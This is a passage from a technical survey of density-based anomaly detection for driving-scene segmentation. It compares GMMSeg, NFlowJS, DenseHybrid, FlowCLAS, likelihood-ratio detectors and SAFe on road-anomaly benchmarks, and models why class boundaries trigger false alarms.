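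A normalizing flow's volume term doesn't prevent the features from shrinking. It accounts for stretching and squeezing inside the flow, but the shrinking happens earlier, in the feature extractor, which isn't invertible and has no volume term. The segmentation loss also does little to prevent it. A logit is a weight vector multiplied by the features, so halving the features and doubling the weights leaves the logit unchanged.

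Uneven shrinking can make unknown objects harder to detect. Suppose normal vectors have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and an unknown object lies 8 from the mean, which adds 64 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If the network shrinks this direction by a factor of 1,000, the loss falls by 6.9 nats and the object is still eight standard deviations from the mean. But a small constant is usually added to the variances. If it is 0.0001, the fitted standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 0.001, and the direction adds only 0.6 to the squared distance.

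If the density is fixed in advance, for instance as a standard Gaussian, the network can instead move all vectors towards the density's peak. The segmentation loss limits this because it penalizes confusing the 19 classes, but it doesn't penalize giving unknown objects similar vectors to known ones.

The methods below avoid the problem by limiting what the likelihood loss can change or by pairing that loss with a second term of opposite sign.

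| Method | What the likelihood loss changes | What the features learn from | Stand-in anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMMSeg | Gaussian mixtures only | Segmentation loss | None |
| NFlowJS | A flow over image patches | Segmentation loss, plus uniform predictions on the stand-ins | Generated patches |
| DenseHybrid | The segmenter, with opposite signs for normal pixels and stand-ins | All the losses | Real images, generated patches or both |
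| FlowCLAS | The flow only | Nothing, since the encoder is frozen | Pasted objects |

### GMMSeg: mixtures that follow the features

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *GMMSeg*, replace the segmenter's softmax layer with Gaussian mixtures. A 1×1 convolution reduces each feature vector to 64 numbers, and each class gets five Gaussians with diagonal covariances. For Cityscapes that makes 95 Gaussians with 12,160 means and variances in total. The class probabilities come from Bayes' rule, with all classes equally likely beforehand:

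$$p(c \mid \mathbf{z}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{z} \mid c)}{\sum_k p(\mathbf{z} \mid k)}.$$

Each training iteration updates the mixtures and the network separately:

1. The network computes features for a batch of images. A memory stores up to 100 of them per class and image, and keeps the latest 32,000 or so for each Gaussian.
2. Within each class, the algorithm divides the stored and current vectors among the five Gaussians by how well each fits, under the constraint that every Gaussian gets an equal total share. It meets the constraint by Sinkhorn iteration, which alternately rescales the shares so that each vector's add up to one and each Gaussian's add up to a fifth of the class.
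3. It computes new means and variances from the weighted vectors, and blends them with the old ones at 0.1% new to 99.9% old.
4. The network computes the class probabilities and updates its own weights to lower the cross-entropy, the usual segmentation loss. The Gaussians stay fixed in this step.

Steps 2 and 3 are one round of expectation-maximization (EM), the standard way to fit a mixture. Because the blending is slow, the Gaussians average over roughly the most recent 1,000 iterations, out of 80,000 in total on Cityscapes. No gradient from the likelihood reaches the network, so the likelihood can't push it toward smaller features. Cross-entropy doesn't either once the Gaussians have caught up, because shrinking the features multiplies all the class densities by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

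The equal shares keep one Gaussian from taking most of a class's vectors, but they don't suit every class. If 10% of road vectors come from cobbles, a Gaussian with a 20% share that covers them must also cover about as many asphalt vectors. The constraint still helped on ADE20K, a general dataset with 150 classes. The mean overlap between predicted and true classes was 46.0% with it and 42.7% with ordinary EM. The overlap was 40.3% without the memory and 44.2% with a single Gaussian per class. Using more than five Gaussians per class brought no further improvement.

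The mixtures don't reduce segmentation accuracy. On Cityscapes, they raised the mean overlap from 80.6% to 81.1% with DeepLabv3+ and from 82.0% to 82.6% with SegFormer, and they also improved the four other architectures that Liang and colleagues tried. Speed fell from 14.2 to 13.4 images per second. Training the network with softmax and fitting the mixtures afterwards works far worse. On ADE20K, classifying with mixtures fitted this way gave an overlap of 31.6%, compared with 46.0% for joint training.

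The anomaly score is the negated density of the best-fitting class. The table gives results, in percent, on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images and on Road Anomaly. The standardized max-logit rescales the largest logit by the usual mean and spread for its class.

| Detector | Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.0 | 45.6 | 20.6 | 68.4 |
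| Standardized max-logit | 36.6 | 14.5 | 25.8 | 49.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, fitted afterwards | 27.8 | 30.2 | 22.9 | 59.2 |
| GMMSeg, DeepLabv3+ | 43.5 | 13.1 | 34.4 | 47.9 |
| GMMSeg, FCN | 32.9 | 16.1 | 24.5 | 57.0 |
| GMMSeg, SegFormer | 50.0 | 12.6 | 57.7 | 44.3 |

GMMSeg clearly beats the Mahalanobis distance here, but the comparison changes two things at once, because the Mahalanobis detector has one Gaussian per class and uses features trained without the Gaussians. The baseline is also fairly weak. In Chan and colleagues' test on the same 100 Lost and Found images, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 8.7%, lower than any in the table. GMMSeg with DeepLabv3+ does better on the hidden Lost and Found test set than on the validation images, reaching an AP of 55.6% and an FPR95 of 6.6%. The flows from 2019 reached at most 4.7% AP on that test set.

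A more informative experiment keeps the network and the number of Gaussians the same and changes only how the Gaussians are trained. When Liang and colleagues trained the means and variances by cross-entropy as well, segmentation accuracy barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.0%, but AP on Lost and Found fell from 43.5% to 17.7%, and FPR95 rose from 13.1% to 51.8%. Cross-entropy depends only on the ratios between class densities. Training can therefore place the Gaussians anywhere that gives the right ratios, including places with hardly any feature vectors, and their densities then no longer measure how common a vector is.

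### NFlowJS: a flow that makes the negatives

GMMSeg's training covers only the known classes. In *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024) add stand-in anomalies, or *negatives*, which they generate instead of taking from a photo collection. Their method, NFlowJS, generates them with a normalizing flow. Unlike the flows described so far, this one models patches of image pixels rather than features, and it is used only to make training data, not at test time.

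Generating a patch means running the flow backwards. Random numbers from a Gaussian go in, and an image patch between 16 and 216 pixels on a side comes out. The training procedure pastes it at a random position in a normal driving image. The segmenter then learns to classify the normal pixels as usual and to spread its probabilities evenly over the pasted ones:

$$L_{\text{seg}} = -\sum_{\text{normal}} \ln p(y \mid \mathbf{x}') + \lambda \sum_{\text{pasted}} \mathrm{JS}(U, p).$$

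Here $\mathbf{x}'$ is the image with the patch, $y$ is the correct class of a pixel, $p$ is the softmax output, $U$ gives all classes equal probability, and $\lambda$ is 0.03. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The flow has its own loss,

$$L_{\text{flow}} = -\ln p_{\text{flow}}(\mathbf{x}_{\text{crop}}) + \lambda \sum_{\text{pasted}} \mathrm{JS}(U, p),$$

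where $\mathbf{x}_{\text{crop}}$ is the piece of the driving image that the patch replaced. The first term makes the flow's patches resemble real street scenes. The second favours patches that the segmenter can't assign to a class, and its gradient passes through the segmenter back to the flow. Together the two terms should produce patches near the edge of the normal data. The flow can't lower its loss by shrinking anything, because its likelihood is over pixels, which training doesn't change.

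Some generated patches inevitably look like real road or sky, and the segmenter should be confident about those. The usual loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $U$ to $p$, grows without limit as confidence increases. With 19 classes, the KL divergence is 8.5 when one class has a probability of 99.99% and the others share the rest equally, and 17.2 when that probability is 99.999999%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.59 in both cases, so using it prevents a few realistic patches from dominating training and making the segmenter uncertain about ordinary road.

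The anomaly score also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, between $U$ and the softmax of the logits divided by 2. The formula as printed gives anomalies low scores, so its sign must be flipped for detection. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence for both training and scoring, instead of KL training and softmax scoring, raised AP on the RoadAnomaly21 validation images from 57.5% to 63.3% and lowered FPR95 from 29.0% to 19.8%.

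The next table compares NFlowJS with the 2019 flows on features, in percent.

| Test set | 2019 flows AP | FPR95 | NFlowJS AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 37.5 | 70.8 | 56.9 | 34.7 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 85.5 | 0.4 |
| Lost and Found, without known classes | 61.7 | 10.4 | 89.3 | 0.7 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 4.3 | 47.2 | 39.4 | 9.0 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 62.1 | 17.4 | 52.1 | 15.4 |

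For the first three rows, Grcić and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and two more varied driving datasets, 25,231 images in all. The 2019 flows were trained only on Cityscapes, so the large gain on RoadObstacle21, with its many road surfaces, can't all be due to the negatives. For the two Fishyscapes sets, NFlowJS was also trained only on Cityscapes, and it improves a lot on real objects but loses AP on pasted ones. Results also vary between papers. On StreetHazards, a simulated test set, Grcić and colleagues report an AP of 22.2% for NFlowJS, while *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) lists 12.1%.

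On the RoadObstacle21 validation images, patches generated by the flow gave an AP of 94.9%. Patches from a generative adversarial network, which is trained to fool a second network, gave 80.8%, and negative features sampled from Gaussians gave 81.8%. Grcić and colleagues attribute the flow's lead over the adversarial network to better coverage of the training data. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a flow for missing any part of that data, whereas an adversarial generator can fool the second network with only a few kinds of patch.

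Training with generated patches instead of real negatives gave mixed results. On driving images with pasted Pascal objects, NFlowJS had an AP of 30.2% and an FPR95 of 32.3%. A softmax detector trained with ADE20K objects as negatives had 33.8% and 35.5%, and one trained without negatives had 5.0% and 48.8%. Another test used aerial photographs of Brasília, with boats and harbours as the anomalies, and changed only the negatives, not the loss. Generated patches gave an AP of 44.1%, compared with 38.4% for ADE20K objects. The ADE20K objects are probably poor negatives for aerial images because they are everyday objects photographed from the side. They suit road scenes better, and there the generated patches work roughly as well as real negatives but no better.

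### DenseHybrid: reading a density from the logits

NFlowJS still scores pixels by the evenness of the softmax, which discards the overall size of the logits. DenseHybrid, a method from 2022, uses that size as a density. Its successor, by Grcić and Šegvić (2023), in *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, can train on real negatives, on patches from a jointly trained flow, or on a mixture. Both versions start from the sum of the exponentiated logits,

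$$\hat p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_c e^{\ell_c}, \qquad p(\mathbf{x}) = \hat p(\mathbf{x}) / Z.$$

The logarithm of $\hat p$ is the negative of the free energy from FlowEneDet. The constant $Z$ would make the density integrate to one, but computing it would require going through all possible images. Pixels can be ranked without $Z$ because it is the same for all of them.

A small extra output layer estimates the probability that a pixel is an outlier, and the score combines the two:

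$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \ln P(\text{out} \mid \mathbf{x}) - \ln \hat p(\mathbf{x}).$$

In the three-class example from the first section, the road has a $\ln \hat p$ of 9.0 and the unfamiliar object has 2.0. Suppose the object looks nothing like the training negatives, so the extra layer gives it an outlier probability of 1%, the same as the road. The road then scores −4.6 − 9.0 = −13.6 and the object −4.6 − 2.0 = −6.6, so the density still separates them. In other cases, the extra layer may separate an object from the road when the density does not.

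Averaging two detectors doesn't always beat the better one. If their errors are independent with mean zero and expected squares $e$ and $\alpha e$, the average has an expected squared error of $(1 + \alpha)e/4$. Averaging therefore helps only if the worse detector's expected squared error is less than three times the better one's ($\alpha < 3$). Correlated errors reduce the benefit, and Grcić and Šegvić find a moderate correlation in their experiments.

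For training, they raise the density on normal pixels and lower it on negatives:

$$L_{\mathbf{x}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ln \hat p(\mathbf{x})] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ln \hat p(\mathbf{x})].$$

$Z$ appears once with each sign and cancels, and so does any constant added to all the logits. The network can no longer gain by raising the density everywhere. The final loss, however, gives up part of this protection. Grcić and Šegvić replace $-\ln \hat p$ on normal pixels with $-\ell_y$, the negative logit of the correct class, which is always at least as large. This term already occurs in cross-entropy, so the combined loss contains it only once:

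$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ln P(y \mid \mathbf{x}) + \ln P(\text{in} \mid \mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ln P(\text{out} \mid \mathbf{x}) - \ln \hat p(\mathbf{x})].$$

Subtracting 10 from every logit lowers the last term by 10 but leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The loss as printed can therefore again fall without any improvement in separation. The training only fine-tunes an already trained segmenter, so it probably stops before this drift in the logits does any damage.

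Lee and colleagues report that the original DenseHybrid, trained with real negatives, reaches an AP of 78.0% and an FPR95 of 9.8% on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 56.9% and 34.7% for NFlowJS. On RoadObstacle21 the two are close, with an AP of 87.1% for DenseHybrid and 85.5% for NFlowJS. The two methods also compute their anomaly scores differently, so the gap on RoadAnomaly21 doesn't measure the value of real negatives alone.

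### FlowCLAS: a frozen encoder and pasted objects

FlowCLAS avoids shrinking features in the simplest way, by freezing the encoder. What trains jointly is the flow and a set of losses that shape its output. Lee and colleagues paste objects from COCO, a large photo collection, into Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions. The frozen encoder turns each image into a feature map, and a flow with 16 coupling steps turns the feature vectors $\mathbf{z}$ into vectors $\mathbf{u}$. The total loss is

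$$L = \alpha L_{\text{ml}} + L_{\text{con}} + L_{\text{ce}} + L_{\text{Lovász}}.$$

$L_{\text{ml}}$ is the usual negative log-density with its volume term, computed only at normal locations. Its weight $\alpha$ is $10^{-6}$, which scales it to about the size of the other losses. $L_{\text{ce}}$ and $L_{\text{Lovász}}$ are segmentation losses on a small classifier attached to $\mathbf{u}$, and $L_{\text{Lovász}}$ approximates the overlap measure.

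The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ first projects each $\mathbf{u}$ to a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with 128 numbers and unit length. It then takes a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, another vector $\mathbf{v}^+$ of the same kind (both normal or both outliers), and a set of vectors $\mathbf{v}^-$ of the opposite kind:

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}^+/\tau}}{e^{\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}^+/\tau} + \sum_{\mathbf{v}^-} e^{\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}^-/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.13.$$

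With a single vector of the opposite kind, the loss is 0.002 if the similarities are 0.9 to the same kind and 0.1 to the opposite kind, and 0.69 if both are 0.9. Extra outlier vectors come from whole COCO images.

At test time Lee and colleagues discard the projection and score each location by

$$s = 1 - \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{C} \ln \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{u};\, \boldsymbol\mu, \Sigma)\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of features and the Gaussian has a learned mean and diagonal covariance. The volume term is missing, so this isn't the density of the feature vector. The coupling layer from the last section shows the difference. It maps (1, 3) to (1, 0.5), and (−1, −3.75) to (−1, 0.5). Under a standard Gaussian both results are equally probable, so they get the same score. With the volume term, their log-densities are −3.16 and −1.77, a fourfold difference in density. Leaving out the term resembles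 using the Mahalanobis distance without the log-determinant, and it may well help for the same reason, since widely spread content no longer scores higher just for being spread out. But it weakens the claim that the score keeps the probabilistic meaning of a flow.

Lee and colleagues trained variants of the flow on the base-size DINOv2 encoder, fine-tuned on Cityscapes, to find out which losses matter. All figures are percentages, without mask post-processing.

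| Training of the flow | Outliers | Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | No | 62.6 | 7.2 | 57.8 | 23.7 |
| With 19-class segmentation | No | 13.0 | 66.3 | 48.1 | 59.8 |
| With normal/outlier segmentation | Yes | 75.4 | 2.4 | 83.9 | 8.2 |
| With segmentation into 19 classes plus outlier | Yes | 75.8 | 3.9 | 86.0 | 7.0 |
| Lowering the likelihood of outliers | Yes | 77.9 | 2.9 | 87.5 | 9.9 |
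| With contrastive loss | Yes | 79.6 | 1.6 | 88.4 | 5.5 |
| With contrastive loss and 19-class segmentation | Yes | 80.7 | 1.4 | 90.6 | 5.0 |

The most surprising result is in the second row, where adding a segmentation loss without outliers cut AP on Lost and Found from 62.6% to 13.0%. This is probably because the loss moves the vectors $\mathbf{u}$ to separate the 19 classes, while the score still measures how well they fit one Gaussian. Detection also collapsed in the GMMSeg experiment that trained the Gaussians with cross-entropy. In both cases, a classification loss changed the density model itself. In ordinary GMMSeg, cross-entropy changes only the features, and EM keeps refitting the density to them.

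Using outliers at all appears to matter more than how they are used, which Lee and colleagues stress is paramount. In their table, every variant with outliers gains at least 12.8 points of AP on Lost and Found and 26.1 on Road Anomaly over likelihood alone, while the variants differ from each other by at most 5.3 and 6.7 points. Simply lowering the likelihood of the pasted objects comes within about three points of the full method's AP, but with twice its FPR95.

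In the first row, FlowCLAS's flow reaches an AP of 62.6% on Lost and Found before it gets any outliers, whereas FastFlow reached only 8.9% with the large version of this encoder. Most of FlowCLAS's lead over FastFlow on that dataset must therefore come from something other than the outliers, such as the design of the flow or its training. The contrastive loss also doesn't improve every metric for every flow. Adding it to FastFlow, apparently on the space-station images of ALLO, raised AP from 29.1% to 40.8% but also doubled FPR95, from 41.7% to 84.9%.

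### Likelihood ratios

With outliers available, one can also model their density separately and score each location by the log-ratio

$$s(\mathbf{z}) = \ln p_{\text{out}}(\mathbf{z}) - \ln p_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{z}).$$

Nayal, Shoeb and Güney proposed UEM, a detector of this kind, in 2025. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis followed that year with ULRE, which also estimates how uncertain the ratio is. Delić and colleagues describe both as tests between learned distributions of normal and outlier features.

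A ratio removes the incentive to shrink the features, because multiplying them all by $a$ changes both log-densities by $-d \ln a$ and leaves their difference unchanged. It is also the best possible score if future anomalies follow $p_{\text{out}}$. If they don't, it can fail where a plain density would succeed. Suppose normal vectors typically have a log-density of −180 under $p_{\text{in}}$, and an unknown object has −400. The density alone would flag the object. But if its log-density under $p_{\text{out}}$ is even lower, at −420, its log-ratio is −20 and it counts as normal.

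This hasn't been a visible problem on the benchmark sets. UEM has an AP of 95.6% on RoadAnomaly21 and 94.4% on RoadObstacle21, and ULRE has 94.2% and 91.1%. Both have an FPR95 below 6% on RoadAnomaly21 and at most 0.2% on RoadObstacle21.

### With and without outliers

SAFe is the best detector here that trains without stand-ins. Its flows model frozen DINOv3 features class by class. The table compares SAFe with FlowCLAS using the large DINOv2 encoder. The last two rows include each method's own post-processing with object masks.

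| Test set | FlowCLAS AP | FPR95 | SAFe AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found validation, no masks | 86.1 | 0.6 | 60.4 | 2.5 |
| Road Anomaly, no masks | 92.0 | 4.0 | 89.7 | 7.6 |
| RoadObstacle21, with masks | 94.2 | 0.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 |
| RoadAnomaly21, with masks | 94.3 | 6.6 | 95.9 | 4.1 |

The encoders are unlikely to explain the gap of almost 26 points on Lost and Found, because SAFe has the newer one, which beat DINOv2 by 3.2 points of AP in Delić and colleagues' own test. Fine-tuning on Cityscapes doesn't explain it either, since FlowCLAS reaches 85.2% without fine-tuning. Its flow reaches 62.6% when trained by likelihood alone, which is very close to SAFe. Training with outliers therefore seems to add about 20 points of AP on small objects in a familiar kind of street.

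On Road Anomaly, training with outliers raises the score of FlowCLAS's flow from 57.8% to 90.6%, but SAFe reaches 89.7% without any. Better features and class labels can apparently replace most of the benefit of outliers on this dataset. Some of FlowCLAS's gain may also come from having trained on similar objects, since COCO and Road Anomaly both contain many animals. Grcić and Šegvić warn that such overlap makes test results too optimistic. Overlap is a less convincing explanation on Lost and Found, where the objects are mostly boxes, toys and car parts.

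A detector trained with outliers may also lose more accuracy when the test roads differ from those it was trained on. Delić and colleagues tested detectors on the static ISSU images from India, scoring only the road, and compared training on Indian roads with training on Cityscapes. After training in India, RbA with outlier exposure had an AP of 95.8% and an FPR95 of 1.7%, about the same as SAFe. After training on Cityscapes, its AP fell to 76.1% and its FPR95 rose to 68.9%, while SAFe still had 93.8% and 1.7%. The AP of PixOOD, which uses neither outliers nor object masks, fell only from 93.1% to 92.3%.

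This can't be attributed to the outliers alone, because SAFe and PixOOD also keep a broadly trained encoder frozen, whereas RbA trains its network on the driving images. FlowCLAS combines a frozen encoder with outliers, so testing it on ISSU would help separate the two explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include it. Without that test, pasted outliers look worthwhile for a vehicle that stays in surroundings like those in its training images. For a vehicle that will drive elsewhere, a frozen encoder with a density fitted to normal images is safer, with outliers added only if they also help on images from the new place.

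## Why class boundaries and small distant regions score as anomalous

A density model learns what the features of road, car or sky look like, but many patches of an ordinary street scene contain more than one class. Where road meets sidewalk, a patch's feature vector may resemble neither class and so get a high anomaly score, even though nothing in the picture is unfamiliar. Near the horizon, where a whole car covers only a few patches, most patches are mixed. The detector may also miss a real obstacle that is too small to fill a patch, because the feature vector then mostly reflects the road.

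### Where the mixing happens

The stride is the most obvious cause, since a single vector has to describe all 256 pixels of a 16×16 patch.

Pixels outside a patch also affect its feature vector, because the vector's receptive field (the area of the image that influences it) is larger than the patch. A patch of pure road next to a kerb can therefore have a vector that is shifted towards those of sidewalk. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the paper on ULRE, gives this kind of influence as a reason for scoring each location separately. ULRE's detector uses three 1×1 convolutions, which add no further mixing between locations, so normal surroundings have less effect on the score of a small anomaly. However, its input DINOv2 features already contain context from the rest of the image.

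Interpolation is the third cause, and its effect depends on what is interpolated. Segmenters often enlarge a coarse feature map inside the network by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new vector as a weighted average of its neighbours. The vector halfway between a road vector and a sidewalk vector is exactly their average, even if neither patch contained both classes. A density model that takes its features after this step scores these averages.

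Interpolating the finished scores is safer because an interpolated score never exceeds the highest of its neighbours, so no new peaks appear. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) computes a negative log-density at each location and then enlarges the score map. Angus and colleagues and Blum and colleagues do the same. But interpolation still spreads existing peaks. Suppose a location scores 400, the locations on either side score 256, and the detector flags everything above 324. The score stays above 324 for 53% of the way to each neighbour, which makes a flagged strip about 17 pixels wide.

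These strips can add up to a large area. If a Cityscapes image has 6,000 pixels of class boundary, about three times its width, the patches along the boundary cover roughly 6,000 × 16 = 96,000 pixels, or 4.6% of the image. A detector that flagged all of them would have a false-alarm rate of nearly 5% from boundaries alone.

### A model of the half-and-half patch

A simple model shows when a blended feature should score as anomalous. Take two classes, A and B, that share a covariance matrix in $d$ dimensions, and rescale the features so that this matrix is the identity. Mahalanobis distance is then ordinary distance. Let the class means be a distance $D$ apart, and let a pure vector be its class mean plus noise:

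$$\mathbf{x}_A = \boldsymbol\mu_A + \boldsymbol\varepsilon_A, \qquad \mathbf{x}_B = \boldsymbol\mu_B + \boldsymbol\varepsilon_B.$$

The squared distance of a pure vector from its own mean averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. For $d = 256$, a cut-off three standard deviations above the average is 256 + 3 × 22.6, or about 324.

Now suppose that a patch with equal parts of A and B gives the average of the two vectors, $\mathbf{z} = \tfrac12(\mathbf{x}_A + \mathbf{x}_B)$. Its offset from the mean of A is

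$$\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol\mu_A = \tfrac12(\boldsymbol\mu_B - \boldsymbol\mu_A) + \tfrac12(\boldsymbol\varepsilon_A + \boldsymbol\varepsilon_B).$$

The first part has squared length $D^2/4$. If the two noise vectors are independent, the squared length of the second part averages $\tfrac14(d + d) = d/2$. The cross term averages zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol\mu_A\|^2 = \frac{D^2}{4} + \frac{d}{2},$$

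and the result for B is the same. In 256 dimensions, this exceeds 324 when $D^2/4$ is more than 196, which means that $D$ is more than about 28. The detector keeps the smaller of the two distances, which raises the requirement slightly, to about 29. The change from normal to anomalous is abrupt. At $D = 26$, fewer than 1% of the blends pass the cut-off, and at $D = 32$ about 98% do.

Blending raises the score by moving the vector away from both means, and lowers it by averaging out half of the noise. If $D$ is below 22.6, the second effect is larger, and the average blend scores as more normal than the average pure vector.

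The noise may also be the same in both halves of the patch, for example when fog or dim light affects both road and sidewalk. Averaging then removes none of it, so the expected squared distance is $D^2/4 + d$, and the blend exceeds the cut-off once $D$ passes about 16.5. Real patches probably lie between these cases, since the two halves share lighting but not texture.

Unequal mixtures are much harder to flag. If A fills a share $w$ of the patch, the squared distance from A's mean averages $(1-w)^2D^2 + (w^2 + (1-w)^2)\,d$ with independent noise, and $(1-w)^2D^2 + d$ with shared noise. The table gives the $D$ at which this average is three standard deviations above its usual value. The 32-dimension columns correspond to the reduced features that Angus and colleagues used.

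| Share of the larger class | 256 dimensions, independent noise | 256 dimensions, shared noise | 32 dimensions, independent noise | 32 dimensions, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| 75% | 51 | 33 | 24 | 19.6 |
| 90% | 107 | 82 | 55 | 49 |

These distances are larger than segmentation requires. Two equally common classes with $D = 6$ overlap so little that the best possible classifier misclassifies only 0.13% of pure vectors. At that distance, a half-and-half blend in 256 dimensions has an average squared distance of 9 + 128 = 137, so it does not score as anomalous. An accurate segmenter can therefore have features whose density doesn't drop at class boundaries.

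This model assumes that a mixed patch maps to the average of two pure vectors, but a network isn't linear and needn't behave that way. It may assign the patch wholly to one class, or map boundary patches to a separate cluster. The average of road and building features might also lie close to the sidewalk cluster. Applying the model to a real segmenter would require $D$ for each pair of neighbouring classes, which the ordinary distances plotted by Mukhoti and colleagues don't provide.

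### What people have seen at boundaries

Papers on anomaly segmentation often report problems at class boundaries, but most of the evidence comes from softmax scores. Angus and colleagues make the broadest claim, that none of the methods they compared, including the Mahalanobis distance, can tell class boundaries from anomalies. But the score maps they print show only softmax confidence, softmax entropy and mutual information, a measure of how much predictions vary under random dropout. They also report that a network branch trained to predict its own confidence learned mostly to outline the classes, because segmentation errors are likely there. They give neither a picture nor a number for the Mahalanobis distance, so their claim has little support for the one method that concerns density.

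Later complaints have the same limitation. *Anomaly Discovery in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation Comparison Networks* (2021) shows high scores along the outlines of trees for softmax confidence and for SynthCP, a detector that regenerates the image from the predicted labels and looks for differences. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes low logits where the predicted class changes. *Maskomaly* (2023) mentions high outlier scores between two known classes without naming the methods responsible, and *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) calls false positives around object boundaries one of the field's main problems. All four papers propose competing detectors, which is a reason to stress the problem. None gives a false-alarm rate for boundary pixels alone. The closest result is from Jung and colleagues, who overwrote the scores near predicted boundaries and saw FPR95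 fall by less than a point.

*Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) measures the effect for softmax. On Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, uncertainty falls as distance from the nearest boundary grows. This also explains why the segmenters were less certain about small objects, whose pixels are all close to an edge. In a square object 160 pixels wide, 19% of the pixels lie within 8 pixels of the outline. The share rises to 56% at a width of 48 pixels and 100% at 16 pixels.

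Softmax would mark boundaries as anomalous even if every feature vector were pure. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that people who draw labels make most of their mistakes along edges. The network is therefore trained on nearly identical edge pixels with different labels, and it does best by dividing its probability between the classes. The textbook calls this *aleatoric* uncertainty because it comes from noise in the data, unlike *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the network hasn't learned and can be reduced with more training data.

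Mukhoti and colleagues measure the first kind of uncertainty with softmax entropy and the second with feature density. In their four example photographs from Pascal VOC, entropy is high along the edges of objects. Density is low across one large patch that the segmenter labelled wrongly, while entropy rises only at that patch's edges. These examples are the only direct evidence in these papers about density near boundaries, and they suggest that density is less sensitive to boundaries than entropy is. But four photographs are too few to establish a rate, and a boundary effect too faint to see in them could still matter at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

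The two-class model can reproduce what Mukhoti and colleagues saw. With $D = 6$ and independent noise, an ideal softmax classifier is less than 95% confident on about half of the half-and-half blends, but on fewer than 1% of pure vectors. The classifier's confidence therefore marks the boundary clearly, while the squared distances of the blends stay far below the cut-off. The general claim by Angus and colleagues could also be right for their Mahalanobis detector, because in 32 dimensions it requires the class means to be only 10 to 13 apart. The two papers' results may well differ because their features differ, but nobody has tested this by measuring $D$ and the boundary scores on the same network.

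*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) treats a large Mahalanobis distance, and so a low density, as a sign of blur, occlusion or a partly visible object. Mukhoti and colleagues interpret low density the opposite way, as a sign of unfamiliarity. A mixed patch fits the first interpretation well, since each class in it is only partly visible.

However, that paper fits one Gaussian to all features together, and in the two-class model such a Gaussian can't detect blends. If A and B contribute equal numbers of vectors, the overall mean lies halfway between the classes, where the blends are. With independent noise, the blends' average squared distance is about 128, half that of a pure vector, no matter how far apart the classes are. High scores at boundaries therefore require a density model that represents the classes as separate clusters, such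 as class-conditional Gaussians or a flexible flow.

Misclassified pixels offer only indirect evidence that density scores mark class boundaries. Blum and colleagues tested how well various scores detect such pixels in a mixture of foggy, unusual and varied street scenes. The nearest-neighbour density reached an AP of 68.0%, about the same as softmax confidence at 67.4%. Unfamiliar scenery, rather than edges, could explain the density's result. Segmenters make many of their errors near edges, but this one got about 39% of the pixels wrong, so its errors must have covered whole regions as well as outlines.

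### Whether pure training patches make it worse

The 90% rule keeps mixed patches out of the training data, but the detector still scores them at test time. More false alarms therefore seem likely at boundaries, and the model supports this for Gaussians.

Suppose that $D = 28$ for road and sidewalk in 256 dimensions, and that 10% of the vectors labelled road are half-and-half blends of the two. Including the blends in the fit moves the road mean slightly towards sidewalk and raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 18.6. The average squared distance of a blend drops from 324 to about 143, well below that of a pure road vector. This removes the false alarms but also some detections. An unknown object that differs from road by 14 units in the same direction, and otherwise varies like road, has a squared distance of about 452 under the pure fit but only 277 under the mixed one.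 In practice road borders on several classes, which would spread the widening over more directions and make it weaker in each.

A flow can avoid this trade-off in principle, because it can give blends a separate region without stretching the road cluster. If blends make up 5% of the training vectors, their rarity lowers their log-density by −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats, which is less than the variation of about 11 nats among the scores of ordinary vectors in 256 dimensions. Blum and colleagues trained on all Cityscapes vectors and describe no purity filter, so their flows could fit boundary vectors too. But Blum and colleagues don't report scores at boundaries, and a boundary between two classes that rarely meet would still be uncommon.

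Vojíř and colleagues found a slight benefit from the 90% rule, but they scored only the road area, which leaves out most boundaries between buildings, poles, trees and sky. Results from Delić and colleagues give a better idea of how many false positives occur at boundaries. SAFe and PixOOD, which both follow the 90% rule, each have an FPR95 of 0.2% on the Fishyscapes Static validation images without any mask post-processing. These images are Cityscapes street scenes with pasted objects, so they have all the usual class boundaries. A rate of 0.2% amounts to at most about 4,200 falsely flagged pixels in an average image. If patches along boundaries cover 96,000 pixels, as in the earlier example, at least 95% of that area must score below the threshold.

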